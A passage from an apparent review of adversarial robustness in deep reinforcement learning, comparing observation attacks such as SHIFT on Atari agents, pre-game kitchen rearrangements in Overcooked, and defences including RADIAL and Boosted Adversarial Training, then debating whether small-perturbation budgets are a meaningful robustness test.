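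On Freeway these defences helped a great deal, and SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored at least as well as the agents with diffusion models. Their rewards were about 43% and 41% lower than the undisturbed DQN agent's, so Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers reward by more than 50% is too broad. Freeway may be unusually easy to defend, since Kaplowitz and colleagues found that the best policy in a short game from the usual start needs no observations.

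The Freeway results for DP-DQN show most clearly how this attack differs from added noise. The agent scored 29.0 under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, but 10.6 under SHIFT-I. DP-DQN can remove a lot of noise from a picture, but that does not help against a plausible false picture, which has no noise in it.

The objection that attackers can seldom edit sensors also applies to SHIFT, whose attacker sees the true state, replaces the agent's frames in real time and knows both the policy and its defences. An agent that knows the environment well might also detect the attack when SHIFT-O makes an object vanish between two frames, and a single true frame can reveal that SHIFT-I's trajectory is imaginary. ATLA is missing from the comparison because Sun and colleagues consider alternating training to require too much computation for images.

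### Onions on the counter

An attacker may also be able to rearrange a room before a robot starts work. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. A single PPO policy controlled both cooks. The attacker could make up to three changes, all before the game began, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. All the changes could also arise in normal play, and the agent saw them accurately.

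To choose the objects, Wang and Liu used the policy's gradients on recorded games to estimate which changes would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. This requires the weights, although objects chosen for one agent also harmed others. The cells give the average score with no changes, with random changes and with chosen changes:

| Training | Coordination Ring | Cross | Double Counters |
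|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 342 → 88 → 37 | 400 → 36 → 5 | 305 → 30 → 9 |
| RADIAL | 274 → 139 → 103 | 288 → 48 → 51 | 218 → 75 → 53 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 312 → 240 → 221 | 392 → 173 → 91 | 331 → 151 → 88 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 373 → 270 → 197 | 460 → 279 → 196 | 353 → 181 → 99 |

Random objects alone made the ordinary agents lose most of their score, so someone could disable them by accident as easily as an attacker could. The agents had always started with empty counters and had learned to cook only in kitchens that looked that way.

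RADIAL, the small-budget defence, beat ordinary training under attack in five of the six kitchens that Wang and Liu tested and did worse in one, and its score without an attack was 20% to 45% lower. Wang and Liu's own defence, Boosted Adversarial Training, first teaches the agent to behave in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one. It then continues reinforcement learning from a mixture of normal, random and adversarial starts. Without the first stage, the agent might never earn a reward in an altered kitchen and so have nothing to learn from. Simply training from varied starts did about as well under attack in four of the six kitchens, so variety accounts for much of the benefit.

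### Whether a small budget is the right test

These results show that a good score under small perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. The test is still worth running, partly because the worst-case reward for a given agent, task and ε is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it exactly. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of robustness is much less obvious in Go. They ask how much computation an attacker needs and whether the program makes blunders that a person would avoid. The first measure changes whenever someone finds a way to train attackers with less computation, and the second depends on human judgement.

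The test also covers ordinary sensor error. A faulty height sensor on Hopper produces the same kind of false reading as an attacker, and a guarantee for every error up to ε holds whatever the cause. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a constant error in one reading ruined a Hopper agent's performance. An adversary is a pessimistic model of a faulty sensor, because real errors rarely push in the most harmful direction at every step. That pessimism may be worth some lost performance in a machine that could injure someone.

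A third argument is that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement. If one attacker's permitted set B′(s) contains another's B(s) in every state, the worst-case reward under B′ can't be higher than under B. An agent that fails against small changes will therefore fail against anyone who can make those changes and larger ones. But the adversarial blocker can't make small changes to the runner's readings, and a Go player can't make them to an opponent's. The argument therefore applies only where sensors can err or an attacker can reach them, which is true of most robots but not of KataGo.

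The SA-MDP is not limited to small changes either, since B(s) can be any set of false observations. It could include every realistic picture, as SHIFT roughly does, but then a low reward might no longer mean that the agent is at fault. If the attacker removes a pedestrian from every frame, even a perfect driver relying on the same camera would hit them. The contests with true observations do not have this problem, because better policies certainly exist. Human amateurs see the same board as KataGo and avoid its mistake, and the runner that couldn't see its opponent won 99% of its games.

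Training against a learned adversary is easier to apply to such contests than smoothing, because it requires only the ability to run the agent, while smoothing requires a definition of a small change. The nine rounds with KataGo suggest that the difficulty is finding enough different attacks to train against. None of these studies tested an agent trained with ATLA against a hostile opponent or in a rearranged room.
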